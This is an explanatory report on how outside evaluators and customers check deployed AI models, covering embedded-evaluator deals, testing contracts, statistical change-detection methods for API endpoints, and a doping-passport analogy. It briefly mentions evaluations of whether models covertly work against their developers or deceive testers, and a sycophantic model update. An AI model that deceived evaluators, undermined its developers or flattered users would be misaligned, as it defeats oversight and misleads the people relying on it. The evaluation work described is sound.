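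In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol based on registered access. OpenAI provided the final checkpoint (a saved state of the model), a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought and answers to a questionnaire. With such material, an evaluator can distinguish what a model can do from what its safeguards allow, while a customer can only guess. But METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report. Evaluators may also have little time. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

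Registered testing can be regular without being unannounced. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several companies shared their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored them. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, independently of product releases. This removes one incentive to prepare a model for a single examination, although the companies agreed to take part and approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

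Once the model is public, a registered evaluator can repeat part of the battery through an ordinary account to check what customers receive. A large difference from the earlier results would need an explanation, and the evaluator could ask the provider to identify the cause. It might be innocent, such as stricter filters on the public version.

Evaluators inside a company could read the deployment log and compare the build serving customers with the one in the safety report. They would be even more useful working with an outside tester, who would send probes as a customer, without warning the company, and keep the answers. The inside evaluator could later look up which build, system prompt and route had produced them, so the tester would no longer have to rely on the model name in the response.

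*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors combine periodic deep assessments with reviews after major changes and continuous automated monitoring of API behaviour and configuration. An audit's conclusions would lapse automatically once their assumptions no longer held. The proposal has four levels of assurance, the first of which corresponds to the best current practice. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, and Brundage and colleagues consider the top two levels not yet feasible. For now, even a well-placed auditor partly depends on the company to keep honest records, which is a reason to keep testing from outside as well.

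### Contracts that restrict testing

A customer's right to test comes from a contract that the provider wrote. Abraham and Bucknall found relevant restrictions at six of the nine developers. Cohere bars use of its service for "benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI don't explicitly ban benchmarking, but their restrictions on uses connected with competing products could plausibly cover it. Among the hosts, Together AI prohibits "competitive analysis or benchmarking".

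The scorecard treats both kinds of clause as a failure to permit benchmarking, so the count of six reflects legal uncertainty more than actual prohibition. A university that tracks refusals is not building a rival model. In the best-known enforcement case, Anthropic cut off a direct competitor, OpenAI, from Claude in July 2025, and press reports named benchmarking among the concerns. That case is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a nonprofit. Still, an unclear clause is a greater risk to a tester who needs access for years than to someone who runs a single benchmark, and a provider can close an account without winning a lawsuit.

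Where the contract allows benchmarking, an unannounced test is hard to distinguish from other permitted use, since customers do not normally explain their requests. Probes for dangerous behaviour are harder to run unannounced, because a request for help with an attack may violate the usage policy whatever its purpose, and automated systems may flag the account. Testers may have to either identify themselves, and so lose the element of surprise, or use milder probes.

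Abraham and Bucknall propose a regulatory safe harbour, a rule that would protect good-faith benchmarking for governance, auditing or academic research. Conditions could include openness about methods, non-commercial intent and notifying the provider "within a fixed disclosure window". The notification condition needs careful drafting, because requiring notice before testing would limit the protection to announced tests. Security researchers commonly tell a software manufacturer about a flaw after finding it but before publishing, and a similar rule here would allow unannounced tests. The safe harbour would also have to protect testers from having their accounts suspended, which is more likely than a lawsuit.

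### Powers and commitments in the European Union

Regulators do not need a provider's consent in the same way. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission's AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model when the provider's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts. It has been able to enforce these powers with fines since August 2026.

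A provider learns of an evaluation under Article 92 before it begins, because the Commission's request for access must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons and set a deadline. Officials could also test through an ordinary account, although they would see only what any other customer sees. Comparing those results with results from the requested access would be a good check for special treatment.

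The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help demonstrate compliance, provides for evaluation by outside experts with "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues explain that "appropriate" can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" methods, none of which the code defines. They suggest matching these terms with three levels of access, from black-box with minimal information to white-box with comprehensive information. The lowest level might suit a minor update to an existing model. That is a reasonable way to limit costs, but the developer decides what counts as minor and can misjudge it. OpenAI expected the GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT sycophantic to have a subtle effect.

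The code also requires signatories to give selected evaluators free access for monitoring after release, and bars legal or technical retaliation against them for testing and publishing, on certain conditions. This protection resembles the proposed safe harbour, but testers whom no company has selected cannot count on it. Evaluators with standing access could choose their own test dates, though the company would still know which accounts were theirs.

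### What the companies have promised

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to the company, in a pledge reproduced in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). The evaluators would verify that the company follows its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess the alignment of models and their training processes. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on 12 September. Later that month both companies, with Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), the accord includes a voluntary promise to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. This promise does not give anyone the right to test without notice.

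Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays for the work and that the two companies were already business partners. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors.

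Anthropic's staff may share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, except for customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes this as the highest of three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without permission. Anthropic cannot veto METR's publications, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

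These terms should let METR examine a model or a record on a day it chooses. This is closer to an unannounced inspection than anything else the large developers have offered, but it is not an explicit right to test the public service without notice. Before Anthropic published the terms, Gyges argued that METR could not be a meaningful check because it was too small and too socially close to Anthropic, which could revoke any authority METR had. METR's freedom to publish answers part of this criticism, because Anthropic could not easily hide an unfavourable finding. But the arrangement is voluntary and gives METR no legal power, so Anthropic could end it to stop an awkward series of tests.

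OpenAI was more cautious. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company published principles for outside assessors in September, including that it should have time to fix findings before publication. Such a delay is common for security flaws. But when OpenAI fixes a problem before publication, people tracking the system from outside have no public explanation for the change at the time. They can match it with the later report only if they have kept dated records.

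On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors, on differing terms. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against their developers. METR's first assignment concerns OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, which trains a model by rewarding its behaviour, and METR can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire will study the internals of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

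Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of its access in unusual detail. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff will review OpenAI's internal alignment tests and have privileged access to a few models, and they can run some of their own evaluations. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on every request for further access, but Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce may not publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, though the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings. Transluce says the arrangement is "not comparable" to employee-level access.

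In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale says that only two of OpenAI's assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate.

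The timetable limits unannounced testing as much as the restrictions on staff do. OpenAI knows who will visit, for how long and most of what they will examine, so the assessors can surprise it mainly through their choice of probes and records. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September, recommended continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least every quarter. A six-week or four-month pilot cannot provide that unless OpenAI extends it, which Transluce expects it to do in early 2027. These first assignments also concentrate on training, internal use and the quality of OpenAI's own tests. An assessor could complete all of them without checking whether the system available to the public has changed since last month. The most dependable way to check is still to use an ordinary customer account and keep careful records.

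## Detecting cheaply that something has changed

Testers have to decide how often to run the battery, and few can afford to send over a thousand requests every hour to catch a small fall in refusals. Chauvin and colleagues mention DailyBench, a project that ran a general benchmark on five models four times a day. It cost $5 a day and stopped after 40 days.

A cheaper test checks only whether an endpoint still produces the same distribution of outputs as before. The tester can then run the expensive battery mostly on days when the distribution has changed. The test is cheaper mainly because retraining or compressing a model usually shifts its probabilities on every input, so the tester can use whichever input is cheapest instead of the harmful requests needed to measure refusals.

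### Comparing two samples of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) tests for a difference by comparing two samples of answers to the same prompts. If the developer has published the weights, the first sample can come from a copy that the tester runs. To follow one endpoint over time, the tester takes the first sample from that endpoint at an earlier date. The test measures the distance between the samples and calculates a p-value, the probability of a distance at least that large if both samples came from the same system. The tester reports a difference if the p-value is below the chosen false alarm rate.

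To measure the distance, Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two answers have the same token. If *k* is that count, averaged over pairs of answers to the same prompt, the distance is

$$D=\bar k(\text{old, old})+\bar k(\text{new, new})-2\,\bar k(\text{old, new})$$

which is a form of a general measure called the maximum mean discrepancy. Suppose an endpoint answers "the cat sat" and "the cat ran" in May, and "a dog sat" and "a dog ran" in June. The two May answers match in two positions, and so do the two June answers. A May answer and a June answer match in half a position on average, so *D* is 2 + 2 − 1 = 3.

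A permutation test can give the p-value. The tester pools the four answers, splits them into two pairs in each of the three possible ways and recalculates *D* each time. Only the original split gives a distance as large as 3, so the p-value is one third. Four answers are too few to establish a change, however different they look. With ten answers on each side, there are over 90,000 possible splits, so the p-value can be very small.

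Counting matching positions measures partial agreement between answers. Counting only identical answers would be simpler, but a small sample of long answers may contain no two that are identical, even from an unchanged model, which leaves nothing to compare.

In simulations, Gao and colleagues asked models to continue 25 Wikipedia passages in five languages, in up to 50 tokens each. With ten answers per prompt and a false alarm rate of 5 per cent, the test had a median power of 77.4 per cent against quantisation and watermarking (a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written). It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 examples. This worked even when the examples were computer code, which supports the idea that the prompts need not resemble the change.

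Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints at nine providers that served four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. They accepted either full or 16-bit precision as faithful to Meta's published weights, and the test still flagged 11 endpoints. Perplexity failed every test, and its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as another company's model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Together AI, which Liang co-founded, passed every test. Gao and colleagues disclose his role and state that no provider learned of the research before publication.

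Each of these audits cost less than a dollar, but the cost adds up for anyone who wants to check hundreds of endpoints every hour.

### Tracking log probabilities

An answer shows only which token the system picked. Log probabilities also show how likely the alternatives were, so each request gives more information. Log probability tracking, the method of Chauvin and colleagues, needs only a one-letter prompt and a one-token answer.

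The tester sends "x", asks for a single token and records the log probabilities of the most likely candidates. Providers that offer this return between 5 and 20 of them. The tester repeats the request to form a first sample and later collects a second sample in the same way, with ten requests in each during the trials. If a token is missing from one of the lists, the tester fills the gap with the lowest value in that list, since the true value cannot be higher. The next step is to average each token's log probability within each sample and take the mean absolute difference between the averages:

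$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Here *n* is the number of distinct tokens across the two samples, and *ā*ᵢ is the average for token *i*. A permutation test shows how often random splits of the pooled requests produce an *S* at least as large as the observed one.

Three candidate tokens might have average log probabilities of −0.5, −1.6 and −2.3 in the first sample and −0.7, −1.4 and −2.3 in the second. *S* is then (0.2 + 0.2 + 0) / 3, or about 0.13. If the values normally fluctuate by only 0.01 between identical requests, almost no random split will produce an *S* that large, and twenty requests are enough to detect the change. The probability of the leading token has fallen from 61 to 50 per cent. A tester who saw only the chosen tokens would need more than 300 answers in each period to detect this fall with a power of 80 per cent and a false alarm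 rate of 5 per cent.

Chauvin and colleagues built a benchmark called TinyChange to compare detection methods. It produces 58 altered versions of a model by applying graded amounts of fine-tuning, pruning (deleting some of the model's weights) or random noise added to the weights. The mildest fine-tuning is one training step on one example. They altered five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and mixed the probes with other traffic to create realistic numerical noise.

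Each method's score was its AUC, the probability that comparing the original model with an altered one gives a larger distance than comparing the original with itself. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The other methods tested were Model Equality Testing and a set of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions from the MMLU benchmark.

| Method | AUC (95% confidence interval) | Yearly cost of hourly sampling at GPT-4.1 prices |
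|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The intervals for log probability tracking and the algebra questions overlap, so the clearest advantage of log probability tracking is its lower price. The costs are for one answer per prompt each hour, so a sample of ten takes ten hours to collect. Collecting all ten every hour would raise the cost of log probability tracking to only about $1.40 a year.

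The methods differ more on small changes. Model Equality Testing reached an AUC of 0.9 on pruned models when half of the weights were removed, the algebra questions when a sixteenth were removed, and log probability tracking when a thousandth or less were removed. All three had trouble detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes the model far less at each step. These results come from small models on the researchers' own machines, and a large commercial service that runs on many kinds of hardware may be noisier.

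### Hourly tracking of 189 endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues also tracked 189 endpoints at ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. An hourly test with a false alarm rate of 5 per cent would produce about 440 false alarms per endpoint each year, so they used a much stricter rule. They compared each block of 24 hourly answers with the block before it. They reported a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint.

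An *S* of 1.0 means that the probability of a typical token has risen or fallen by a factor of about 2.7. The field study therefore looked for much larger shifts than one step of fine-tuning is likely to cause, and it probably missed many small ones.

It found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints at seven providers. Two of them appeared on both the free and the paid endpoint for the same model, so there may have been only 35 separate events. Observation time across all endpoints totaled 42.8 years, which gives 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. Fireworks had the highest rate, at 2.2, and OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none.

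Open-weight models accounted for 34 of the 37 changes, partly because they made up most of the sample. The rate of change was also higher at the seven companies serving open models, about 1.1 a year compared with 0.3 at OpenAI, xAI and Microsoft's Azure.

The main obstacle to wider use is that most endpoints don't return log probabilities. Of the 710 that responded on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers, only 164 (23 per cent) did. Providers can also make the method more expensive. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 models reached through OpenRouter, though not through its own API. At the same prices and one request an hour, this raises the yearly cost from $0.14 to about $1.70.

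### Inputs with two equally likely answers

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), a method for endpoints that return only text. A border input is a prompt for which two or more tokens are tied, or almost tied, as the most likely first token of the answer.

Such prompts are very sensitive at low temperature. If a small change to the model raises the score of one tied token by 0.01, that token's probability at a temperature of 1 rises from 50 to 50.25 per cent, which nobody would notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises from 50 to over 99.99 per cent. If one token had already led by 2, the system would give that token every time at this temperature, both before and after, and the tester would not detect the change.

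The paper expresses this as a ratio of signal to noise. For two candidate tokens the formula reduces to

$$\text{SNR}^2=\frac{p(1-p)\,\delta^2}{T^2}$$

where *p* is the probability of one token, *δ* is how far the change moves the gap between their scores, and *T* is the temperature. If the tokens are tied, *p*(1 − *p*) stays at one quarter as the temperature falls, so the ratio grows without limit. If one token leads, *p*(1 − *p*) shrinks faster than *T*² does, and the ratio falls to zero.

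Chauvin and colleagues found many exact ties, although scores can take so many values that ties should almost never occur. They attribute the ties to rounding and to numerical variation between identical requests. B3IT thus uses the noise that hampers other tests. A provider that adopted fully deterministic software might remove much of that noise at temperature 0, and the tester would then probably have to use a slightly higher temperature.

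The method has two stages. In the first, the tester sends many one-token prompts three times each at the lowest available temperature and keeps those that produce more than one first token. If a prompt has two equally likely first tokens, three tries produce both 75 per cent of the time. The tester then sends each chosen prompt 50 times to record which tokens it normally produces. In the second stage, the tester sends the same prompts a few more times and compares the new tokens with the recorded ones.

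The simplest rule is to report a change whenever a token appears in one set of answers but not in the other. If *k* tokens are equally likely and the model has not changed, the probability of a false alarm on one prompt is at most

$$k\left(1-\frac1k\right)^{n_1}+k\left(1-\frac1k\right)^{n_2}$$

where *n*₁ is the number of reference answers and *n*₂ the number of later answers. With two tokens and 50 reference answers, the first term is negligible. Three later answers miss one of the tokens with a probability of 2 × (1/2)³, or 25 per cent, and ten miss one with a probability of about 0.2 per cent. These figures assume an even split. If a system gave one token 80 per cent of the time, three answers would miss one of the tokens 52 per cent of the time.

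The probability of missing a real change is at most *p*₁ⁿ¹ × *p*₂ⁿ², where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of the old and new tokens that belong to both sets. If the model now gives only one of the two original tokens, *p*₁ is one half and *p*₂ is 1. The tester would miss the change only if all 50 reference answers were that token, which is practically impossible. False alarms are therefore the bigger problem when the later sample is small.

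Using more prompts helps only if the tester combines the results sensibly. If the tester sends five prompts three times each and raises an alarm whenever a token is missing, an unchanged model will cause a false alarm 76 per cent of the time. In their experiments, Chauvin and colleagues instead measured how far the token frequencies on each prompt had moved and averaged this distance over the five prompts. The distance is 0 if the frequencies are identical, 0.5 if an evenly split prompt now gives only one of its two tokens, and 1 if all the tokens are new. An unchanged model reaches an average of 0.5 only if all five prompts miss a token, which happens about once in 1,000 tests. Five prompts sent ten times each also outperformed a single prompt sent 50 times.

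On TinyChange, this time with nine models of up to 9 billion parameters, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly tests costing $2.20 a year. It still scored 0.87 when the only change was one step of fine-tuning. Model Equality Testing did better at temperature 0 than in its original form, but it cost $67 a year to reach 0.88. The same research group designed TinyChange, log probability tracking and B3IT, so an independent comparison would be valuable.

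### Border inputs on commercial services

Chauvin and colleagues tried up to 2,000 prompts on each of 131 commercial endpoints and found at least one border input on 102 of them (78 per cent). Some models write hidden reasoning before they answer, so the tester cannot see the first token they produce. This hidden reasoning ruled out two endpoints on Amazon's Bedrock. The host can matter as much as the model. An earlier search found dozens of border inputs for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on Anthropic's own API but none in almost 15,000 requests through Bedrock.

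For the field test, Chauvin and colleagues followed 53 endpoints for 23 days, sending each prompt three times a day. They counted a change only if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four. Eight endpoints met this condition. The rule filters out chance results, but it also excludes brief faults like the 16-hour Grok incident and any change in the first or last days of the study.

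A change usually breaks the ties, so the tester has to search for new border inputs after each alarm. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using the same prompts for every model. Its program, Stability Monitor, sends 800 short requests every few hours, converts the answers into embeddings (lists of numbers that represent their meaning), and compares the distribution of the embeddings with a baseline.

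Stability Monitor also accumulates evidence over successive comparisons, so a difference too small to establish in one test can become convincing after many. In trials on the researchers' own endpoint, it detected a new model, different serving software and quantisation at the next test, but it took 18 tests to detect a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) connects this kind of monitoring to an older branch of statistics concerned with detecting when a process changes, and so treats it as a trade-off between false alarms and delay.

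In November 2025, Leshin and colleagues monitored the model Kimi K2 at several providers. They detected no changes at the endpoint run by its developer, Moonshot, but nearly every test of DeepInfra's endpoint triggered an alarm. An endpoint that constantly switches between machines may never have a stable baseline. In that case, the alarms are evidence that the service varies, but they can't be used to tell when something new has happened.

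### Checking a reseller's model

Many customers reach models through relays, which resell access to several companies' models through one interface. A relay can charge for an expensive model and serve a cheaper one. To detect this, a tester compares the relay with a trusted endpoint for the advertised model, such as the developer's own API.

Miao, Huang and colleagues, in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (October 2026), rely on the fact that language models asked to choose "at random" pick some options more often than others. Their five probes, two in Chinese and three in English, ask for a choice from a fixed set such as letters, numbers or colours. The tester collects 1,000 answers per probe from the trusted endpoint once and keeps them. Each audit then collects 50 answers per probe from the relay, or 250 requests in total.

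For each probe, a chi-squared test compares how often the two endpoints chose each option and produces a p-value, *p*ⱼ. Miao and colleagues combine the five values with a formula that gives most weight to the smallest:

$$T=\frac15\sum_{j=1}^{5}\tan\left[\pi\left(\tfrac12-p_j\right)\right],\qquad p=\frac12-\frac1\pi\arctan T$$

Suppose four probes each give a p-value of 0.5 and the fifth gives 0.001. The four add nothing to the sum, so *T* is about 64 and the combined p-value is about 0.005. One probe that detects a difference between the two models is therefore enough to raise an alarm, even if the other four do not detect it.

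Miao and colleagues tested all 240 ways of replacing one of 16 models with another, including replacements within the same family. For each of the four models whose costs they analysed, an audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048, and the test made the correct decision more than 99.5 per cent of the time. This accuracy is an average over 15 substitutes and one honest endpoint, so it would stay above 99.5 per cent even if the test wrongly rejected the honest endpoint one time in twenty.

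A relay is more likely to be falsely accused when it serves the right model with different settings. Miao and colleagues tried 26 such alterations on the four models. With mild ones, such as a neutral system prompt, Claude Sonnet 5.5 still passed at least 69 per cent of the audits. DeepSeek's model passed at most 1 per cent when the researchers added an instruction such as answering in lower case. A failed audit does not prove that a relay has swapped the model. This sensitivity is useful for monitoring a deployed system, because a new system prompt changes what users receive. The relay test becomes a test for change over time when the endpoint's own earlier answers are the reference.

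*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents an alternative method that uses questions about facts at the edge of a model's knowledge, where its stable answers, including wrong ones, help to identify it. The method detected all 155 substitutions in a trial and flagged 7 of 28 endpoints on six commercial platforms. It raised no false alarms on 16 honest endpoints, but a sample that small is compatible with a false alarm rate as high as 17 per cent. In simulations where a relay sent as few as 15 per cent of requests to another model, the method detected this 95 per cent of the time. An audit of GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67.

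### Choosing a method

| Method | Access needed | Cost | Sensitivity | Conditions in which it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Text answers, and earlier answers or a trusted copy | Under $1 per audit; $146 a year for hourly sampling | Usually detects quantisation; weak on very small changes | Too few answers; hourly use on a small budget |
| Log probability tracking | Log probabilities of the first token | $0.14 a year for one request an hour | One step of fine-tuning | No log probabilities; changes that affect only later tokens |
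| B3IT | First output token, control of temperature | $2.20 a year for 15 requests an hour | One step of fine-tuning, slightly less reliably | No tied prompts; hidden reasoning |
| Stability Monitor | Short text answers | 800 short requests per test | Quantisation at once; a small temperature change after 18 tests | Servers that vary constantly |
| Relay test | Text answers and a trusted reference | $0.003–0.048 per audit | Replacement of the whole model | No trusted reference; different settings look like a different model |

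Log probability tracking is the obvious choice where the endpoint supports it, and B3IT is the best substitute where the first token is visible. If the model's reasoning is hidden, the tester has to compare final answers. The Rank-based Uniformity Test needs a local copy of the reference model (*DiFR*, 2025), so it is unsuitable for closed models. Replacing the hardware can set off the most sensitive tests even if the weights stay the same.

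### What an alarm means

These tests can show that something changed, but not whether the change matters. One of the 37 suspected changes in the log probability study probably came from a superficial alteration to the tokenizer, the software that converts text into tokens and back. The decoded tokens changed, but their probabilities stayed the same. The failure of a safety classifier would matter far more, yet these tests might not detect it.

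Distance is only a rough guide to how much a change matters. Gao and colleagues found that it accounted for about 39 per cent of the variation in accuracy gaps between endpoints on programming tasks. Some pairs of endpoints were far apart even though both got almost everything wrong, because they failed in different ways. Measuring the effect of a change requires a battery that tests the behaviour in question.

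Most of the suspected field changes are also unconfirmed. Chauvin and colleagues asked several providers about changes they had detected by the summer of 2025. xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius would not share details, although Nebius said it makes changes regularly. One of the eight B3IT detections matches an entry in Together AI's public changelog for 29 January 2026, when the company redirected an old Mistral model to a different one. Two others may be related to a similar entry. Leshin and colleagues obtained the best confirmation. After an alarm in December 2025, the provider Parasail told them it had switched hardware suppliers because a machine had failed.

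These few matches show that the methods can detect real events on commercial services. How many of the other alarms were false is unknown, because nobody outside the providers knows when the systems stayed the same. The thresholds are strict enough that most of the 37 are probably not due to chance alone, but an unusual load or a temporary move to other machines could explain some.

The absence of an alarm is even weaker evidence. A prompt consisting of the letter "x" doesn't trigger a cyber classifier, so a tester could send it for a year without noticing that the provider had made the classifier stricter. A test through the API also misses changes to an application such as Claude Code, and a test of the first token misses changes that only make answers end sooner. *AgentProv* (2026) partly addresses this gap by comparing how often an endpoint chooses each available tool, which is closer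 to what matters for an AI agent.

Faults that affect only some requests are also hard to catch. When Anthropic's router misdirected 0.8 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests, a probe sending one request an hour would have had about a 17 per cent chance of reaching a wrong server at least once in a day. A single odd answer would have had little effect on the average of that day's 24 answers. Cheap tests work best when a provider changes the system for everyone and leaves it changed.

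A tester can run a cheap test every hour and the full battery soon after each alarm, while the old baseline is still recent. The tester should also run the full battery periodically, even when there has been no alarm.

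## How sport builds an individual profile: the Athlete Biological Passport

Anti-doping organisations have kept longitudinal profiles of athletes, called Athlete Biological Passports, since 2008. They repeatedly test an athlete's blood and urine, and a statistical model recalculates the limits expected for that athlete after every test. They can ban an athlete based on the profile without finding a drug in any sample. A false alarm can end a career, so lawyers and rival experts have contested the method in detail. Researchers have also given volunteers drugs to find out how much doping the method misses.

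### From one limit for everybody to a limit for each athlete

The drug tests that sports bodies introduced in the 1960s look for a banned substance in urine or blood. According to *The Athlete Biological Passport* (Sottas, Robinson and colleagues, 2011), these tests work well for substances that the body does not make, such as stimulants. They work much less well for erythropoietin (EPO), a hormone that stimulates red blood cell production and so increases the supply of oxygen to the muscles. Synthetic EPO closely resembles the natural hormone and may be detectable for only hours or days, but its effect on the blood lasts much longer.

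In the mid-1990s some federations therefore began to measure the effect of doping instead. They set an upper limit for haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red cells, or for haematocrit, the share of blood volume that red cells occupy. They temporarily suspended athletes who exceeded the limit.

A single limit has to be high enough to spare healthy athletes with naturally high values, which leaves everyone else a wide margin for doping. Athletes could also adjust their doses to stay below it. In a trial designed to imitate real doping habits, researchers halved a volunteer's dose of EPO once haematocrit passed 45 per cent and replaced it with salt water above 50 per cent. Robinson, Sottas and colleagues later used samples from the trial to compare population limits with individual ones in *Bayesian detection of abnormal hematological values to introduce a no-start rule* (2007).

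Steroid testing had run into the same difficulty. In 1983 the International Olympic Committee began to treat a ratio of testosterone to epitestosterone above 6 as a sign of doping. Epitestosterone is a related substance that does not increase when someone takes testosterone. A few years later, researchers found people whose ratio was naturally high. Other people have a very low ratio because they lack both copies of a gene involved in excreting testosterone, a common trait in Asia. They could take testosterone and stay under 6.

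In *From population- to subject-based limits of T/E ratio to detect testosterone abuse*, Sottas, Saudan and colleagues (2008) were surprised that laboratories still screened the ratio of testosterone to epitestosterone (T/E) with a population limit, since one person's ratio varies little compared with the differences between people. The same is true of haemoglobin. An athlete's own earlier results are therefore a much better guide to what is normal for that athlete than other athletes' results.

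### What the passport records

The International Cycling Union introduced the first passports in 2008, and the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) published guidelines for other sports in 2009. The passport now has three modules. The haematological module uses blood samples to look for EPO and transfusions. The steroidal module, in use since 2014, tracks several steroid ratios in urine. The endocrine module, which WADA added in August 2023, looks for signs of growth hormone.

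The haematological module is the oldest and has the most published evidence. Its two main markers are the concentration of haemoglobin, in grams per litre, and the OFF-score, which combines haemoglobin with the percentage of red cells that are reticulocytes, or newly made:

$$\text{OFF-score}=\text{Hb}-60\sqrt{\text{Ret\%}}$$

An athlete with 150 g/L of haemoglobin and 1 per cent reticulocytes has a score of 90. A course of EPO might raise haemoglobin to 155 and reticulocytes to 2 per cent, which lowers the score to about 70. When the athlete stops, the extra red cells survive for a time, but the body responds by making fewer new ones. If haemoglobin is then 160 and reticulocytes have fallen to 0.4 per cent, the score is about 122, so it can reveal doping after the drug has gone. A transfusion also suppresses the production of new cells. An unusually high or low score is therefore suspicious.

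*Altitude and Erythropoietin*, a review of how both affect the blood, classes the reticulocyte percentage itself as a secondary marker, along with the Abnormal Blood Profile Score, which combines seven blood measurements. Secondary markers support a suspicion that the main markers have raised.

### How the limits adapt

The statistical method comes from *Bayesian detection of abnormal values in longitudinal biomarkers* (Sottas and colleagues, 2007). It starts with what researchers know about comparable athletes, called a prior, and gives more weight to the individual's own results as they accumulate.

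The calculation involves two kinds of variation. Athletes differ from one another in their usual level, and each athlete's results also vary around that level from test to test. Roshan, Ferguson and colleagues (2021), in *A comparison of methods to generate adaptive reference ranges in longitudinal monitoring*, give a simple version. Let *μ* be the population mean, *τ* the standard deviation between athletes, *σ* the standard deviation within one athlete, and *ȳ* the average of the athlete's *n* earlier tests. The next result should then have a mean *m* and a variance *s*² of

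$$m=\frac{\mu/\tau^2+n\bar y/\sigma^2}{1/\tau^2+n/\sigma^2},\qquad s^2=\sigma^2+\frac{1}{1/\tau^2+n/\sigma^2}$$

The expected value *m* is a weighted average of the population mean and the athlete's own average. The variance *s*² is the sum of the athlete's ordinary variation, which never disappears, and the uncertainty about the athlete's usual level, which shrinks with every test. The 99 per cent limits are *m* ± 2.58*s*.

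In an invented example, the population mean for haemoglobin is 148 g/L, with a standard deviation of 7 between athletes and 5 between tests of the same athlete. One athlete's tests average 140.

| Earlier tests, averaging 140 | Expected value (g/L) | 99% limits (g/L) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 148 | 126–170 |
| 1 | 143 | 126–159 |
| 5 | 141 | 127–155 |
| 20 | 140 | 127–153 |

On a first test, a value of 160 g/L is unremarkable, since about one clean athlete in twelve would exceed it. After five tests averaging 140 g/L, the same value is well above the athlete's upper limit. The expected range narrows mostly in the early tests. Fifteen more tests lower the upper limit by only about 2 g/L, because the athlete's values still vary normally from test to test.

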